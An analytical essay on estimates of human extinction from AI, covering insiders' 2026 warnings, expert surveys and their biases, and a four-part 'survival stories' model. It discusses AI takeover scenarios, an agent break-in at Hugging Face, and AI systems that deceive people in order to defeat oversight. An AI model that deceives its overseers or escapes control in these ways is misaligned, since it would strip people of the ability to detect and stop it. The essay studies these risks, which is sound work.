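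Even if extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms, that would not show that they should stop. Schools interrupt lessons for fire drills because of the harm a fire could do. *Nature and the machines* makes this objection to the editorial, accusing the journal of failing to consider the consequences of being wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a false alarm also does harm if it leaves a powerful technology in a few hands. Weighing the two mistakes requires some idea of how likely the catastrophe is.

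## The extinction warnings of autumn 2026 and their percentages

In the autumn of 2026, several people who had helped to build AI systems publicly estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

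Coxon wrote mainly about what his colleagues believed. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as saying that the people building AI think it could kill everyone within the decade, and that executives admit more fear in private than in the press. He thought that many OpenAI staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt they had to race because a less careful company would otherwise get there first.

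The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes his admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. *‘AI could kill all humans’* (Financial Express) notes that the 10% was Hubinger's own figure, not the company's, and that he later called the risk from current models low.

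Others soon gave higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote in TIME on 3 October that he saw "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI smarter than people (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving, 2026). The next day, *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned because he thought the company's culture was "broken".

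Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September. Two months later, he gave three lectures in Toronto, which 80,000 Hours republished with an introduction by Rob Wiblin as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By "takeover" he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people would have as little chance of stopping them as a private citizen has of stopping the American military. He thought many people would probably die, but his definition of a takeover doesn't require deaths.

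Christiano based this partly on the speed of recent progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports two of his examples. On a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours, the share that AI systems did acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year, and he thought AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. He also thought the break-in at Hugging Face had unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for full control. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, after whom the lectures are named, found them terrifying and planned to pass the message on to a group of government leaders.

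### Whether the warnings were marketing

Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic's initial public offering, which might value the company at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took the post for a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". The suspicion of marketing is reasonable, because Anthropic has long presented itself as the industry's careful company, and an employee's frightening but honest warning might help it.

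This explanation fits Coxon poorly. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares vest only after six. By leaving when he did, he gave up his stake shortly before the sale. He still had a financial interest through his shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI of recklessness too. The blogger Zvi mentions in *AI #195* that, by the time of Anthropic's sale on 19 November, Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

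Hubinger gave up nothing comparable. He kept his job, and if he holds shares, as Anthropic's longer-serving staff usually would, he stood to gain from a successful sale. But he told potential investors that the company could not yet solve the main safety problem its product might create. Advertisements rarely do that, and he could have praised the company's safety work without mentioning that it lacked a plan.

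Christiano recommends slowing down, which would probably cost OpenAI money, but safety researchers have interests of their own. According to Infobae, Gizmodo remarked that some AI safety organisations raise funds and that urgency helps them, although it thought it cynical to leave the explanation there. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies. When asked about marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

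So most of these people probably mean what they say, which makes Coxon's claim about his colleagues' beliefs more credible but doesn't make the beliefs true. Forlini quotes two journalists, Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg, who complained that Coxon had published no documents and described no specific wrongdoing. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he was worried about what the competitive pressure would lead to later.

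Forlini also complains that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do, though Coxon's thread did suggest agreements between American companies on the pace of development, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. Security experts interviewed by Scientific American wanted something less drastic. They thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*).

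Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* gives three reasons why people at AI companies who have these fears keep building AI. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risk, they think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and they fear that a rival will build it first. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade that he would leave if he did not think his work reduced the danger. Irving is more critical of the companies, and told Reuters that they exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement, since any of them could stop by itself.

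### What a p(doom) figure leaves out

A percentage for "doom" means little without an outcome, a date and any conditions attached. The warnings differed on all three.

| Person | Chance | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Thirty years | None |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies | None given | None |
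| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | None |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | None |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | None given | Companies build AI as fast as they can |

Christiano's estimates of 15% and, two months later, 50% are not directly comparable, because the 50% applies only if companies take the fastest and easiest route, which he hopes they won't. He did become more worried over those months. His estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating rose from a half to about two thirds, though he warned that the data behind it were weak.

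The estimates also cover different periods. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over the decade, it would come to about 1% a year. Christiano's September figure for the first year alone was four times that, but it was for loss of control, which some people might survive. We therefore can't tell from these figures which man is more pessimistic about extinction.

Readers can also confuse what an AI could do with what it will do. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), Patel summarises Christiano as giving a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. This is a forecast of an ability, so to get the chance of an overthrow, Christiano would have to multiply it by the chance that such a system tried and succeeded.

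Estimates from well-known people vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and about 20% from Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, says any figure is a wild guess but that doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

### What the surveys found

Surveys are a better guide to a whole group's views than statements from a few famous people. AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 for experts and for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. In February 2026, the organisers of a private summit on threats to human survival surveyed the leaders and researchers who attended.

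| Group | Outcome | By when | Sample | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None given | 2,778 in the whole survey | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | None given | Part of the same survey | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | Part of the same survey | 5% |
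| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None given | 1,489 answers | 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 2100 | Among 80 experts in several fields | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 2100 | 89 | 0.38% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | 2100 | 59 | 25% |

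The median is the middle answer when researchers rank all the answers from lowest to highest. The mean is usually higher in these surveys because a few people give very large figures. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, for example, the median was 10% and the mean 18%, so a newspaper could make the same group sound almost twice as worried by reporting the mean.

The safety leaders' median is about 65 times the superforecasters', but the two groups answered different questions. The tournament asked about something close to literal extinction. The summit's question included permanent disempowerment, and one leader put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The summit's question also didn't mention AI, and another respondent thought most of the risk would come from nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, so the 25% is not strictly a p(doom).

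### How wording and selection change the answer

AI Impacts' 2023 survey inadvertently shows how wording can affect estimates of extinction risk. Researchers asked about extinction caused by losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction gave 5%. The first figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction; misuse is another. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

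This also makes it risky to conclude that researchers' fear doubled between 2023 and 2024. The median rose from 5% to 10% compared with the broad question from 2023, but it didn't rise compared with the question about losing control.

Estimates are higher for milder outcomes, even over shorter periods. The survey of 272 experts discussed earlier put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at more than 20%, but its definition of catastrophe could include an expensive cyberattack that killed nobody. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, it could also include intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with Hubinger's, which is for human extinction.

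Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2024 survey replied, so the results could be biased if worried researchers were more likely to reply than others. For example, if 100 of 1,000 researchers put the chance of doom at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%, the true mean is 4.8%. If 30% of the worried researchers reply but only 8% of the others do, the survey gets 102 answers with a mean of 10.2%, more than twice the true figure. The median stays at 2%, which is a good reason to prefer it. The bias could also go the other way if the most worried researchers were too busy to fill in forms.

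Selection bias was much stronger at the summit. People rarely attend a meeting about human extinction unless they already think it a serious possibility, and the published figures cover only the 59 who agreed to share their answers. One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had then given them influential memos to read. The organisers replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Even so, the answers varied widely, from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

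Palisade admits a similar problem with its interviews. It approached people through its own contacts, safety staff are over-represented, and those with something to say were more willing to appear. The interviews are good evidence that some employees hold these views, but not of how common the views are.

The tournament took place before ChatGPT, and its participants underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This miss weakens the argument for simply deferring to the superforecasters because of their record. It doesn't show that their 0.38% estimate for extinction is too low, since a person can underestimate AI's mathematical ability and still be right about how hard it is to kill everyone.

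### The survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to build an estimate from smaller judgements. They argue that humanity has four main ways to survive AI, which they call survival stories:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
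4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

If even one of these holds, humanity survives. Doom requires all four to fail:

P(doom) = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × F₄

Here F₁ is the chance that the technical plateau fails, F₂ is the chance that a ban fails given that the technical plateau has already failed, and so on. If each story has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance of holding, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%.

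| Chance that each story holds | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

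The pessimist's result is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by a factor of only nine on each line, because multiplying the four lines compounds the difference. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance. They calculate a range of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be about 32%, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316.

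They define "doom" more broadly than extinction. The term includes a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes AI that rules politically but leaves people much freedom in their private lives. They also consider the next few thousand years, so a result of 6.25% can't be compared with Hubinger's figure for a decade.

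That long period makes each story harder to believe. A ban would have to survive every change of government and every temptation to cheat. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because even a 0.1% chance of failure each year gives about a 63% chance of at least one failure over a thousand years. Technical barriers would have to hold against today's methods and any invented later. Cappelen and colleagues add that stopping short of superintelligence might not be enough, since millions of human-level systems could also be dangerous.

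### Where people disagree

The method is most useful for showing why two people hold their views. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of doom at about 5%. Ana is 90% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful, but has little faith that anything else would prevent doom. Ben expects powerful AI and doubts that anyone will ban it, but trusts alignment and oversight.

| Chance that each story fails | Ana | Ben |
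|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment | 80% | 25% |
| Oversight | 70% | 25% |
| P(doom) | 5.0% | 5.1% |

Now suppose AI starts to improve much faster, and both become certain that there is no technical barrier. Ana's estimate rises to about 50%, while Ben's rises only to 5.6%. Before this change, a survey of only their total estimates would have shown agreement.

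The people in this debate rely on different lines of that table. Eisikovits's 2023 essay depended mostly on the limits of AI, so METR's results weaken his case more than they would Ben's. Thorstad is more hopeful about alignment because language models understand human morality. Yudkowsky and Soares have little faith in alignment or oversight and want an international ban. The break-in at Hugging Face should worry anyone who relies on oversight, since OpenAI took so long to notice it.

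But the same incident might make a ban more likely. Coxon thought that warning shots like this one had made agreements between American companies easier to reach. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody demands a ban, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They think safety researchers should plan how to use an accident to win support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

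One weakness of the calculation is that people may put in the chance that oversight fails in general instead of the chance that it fails once alignment has failed. Oversight is more likely to fail if a system's goals have gone wrong in a way that makes it good at deceiving people. Changing the moderate optimist's last figure from a 50% to a 90% chance of failure raises the total from 6.25% to 11.25%.

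The result also depends on how many stories someone counts. Adding a fifth with a 50% chance of holding would halve the moderate optimist's total to about 3.1%. RAND's study suggests one such story, in which a hostile AI attacks but cannot kill enough people or hold on to power. Cappelen and colleagues allow for other stories but see no obvious reason why these would justify the strong optimist's figures.

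They think the risk is at least 5%. If there is a 20% chance that neither plateau holds, alignment and oversight together must save humanity more than 75% of the time to keep the risk of doom below 5%. This shows how confident an optimist has to be, but not that such confidence is unreasonable, because someone convinced that AI will stall can put the chance that neither plateau holds far below 20%.

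### Whether the numbers mean anything

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide government policy. They considered three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, but there are no comparable past cases for AI wiping out a species. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do. That leaves personal judgement, which deserves trust only if the forecaster has special knowledge or a proven record on similar questions.

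A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much in judging her estimate of extinction risk. Suppose she gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none happens. That would occur about 37% of the time if she were right, and about 99% of the time if the true chance were 0.01%. Even with 100 such forecasts, we could barely distinguish a good estimate from one that is a hundred times too high.

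Several people who give the numbers agree with much of this. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling". Christiano said in Toronto that he had no quantitative model or reference class and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion, but he still wants companies to slow down.

That is consistent, because people often have to act before they can measure a risk. A company that trains a more powerful model has treated the danger as small enough to accept, whether or not it has put a number on it. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison isn't exact, since an aircraft engineer could support the figure with tests and past crashes, but few passengers would feel safer if Boeing instead said it had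 no idea of the odds.

Cappelen and colleagues similarly say that it is easy to "throw up one's hands" at the question, and that splitting it into parts makes progress possible. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that multiplying four guesses together still gives a guess. They would be right about the total, because nobody can measure the chance of extinction, but researchers can gather evidence on the separate parts, for example by measuring how often monitoring catches a misbehaving agent.

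How much precision people need depends on the decision. Suppose a one-year delay in AI development would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, but would also postpone medicines that could have saved a million people. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if the chance of extinction were above about 0.12%. That would be the case at the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but not at the strong optimist's 0.01%.

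If the delay cut the risk by only a hundredth, the threshold would rise to about 1.2%, above the superforecasters' figure. None of the percentages in this dispute is an estimate of how much a delay would help. Justifying cheaper measures, such as outside audits and compulsory incident reports, requires far less agreement about the size of the risk.
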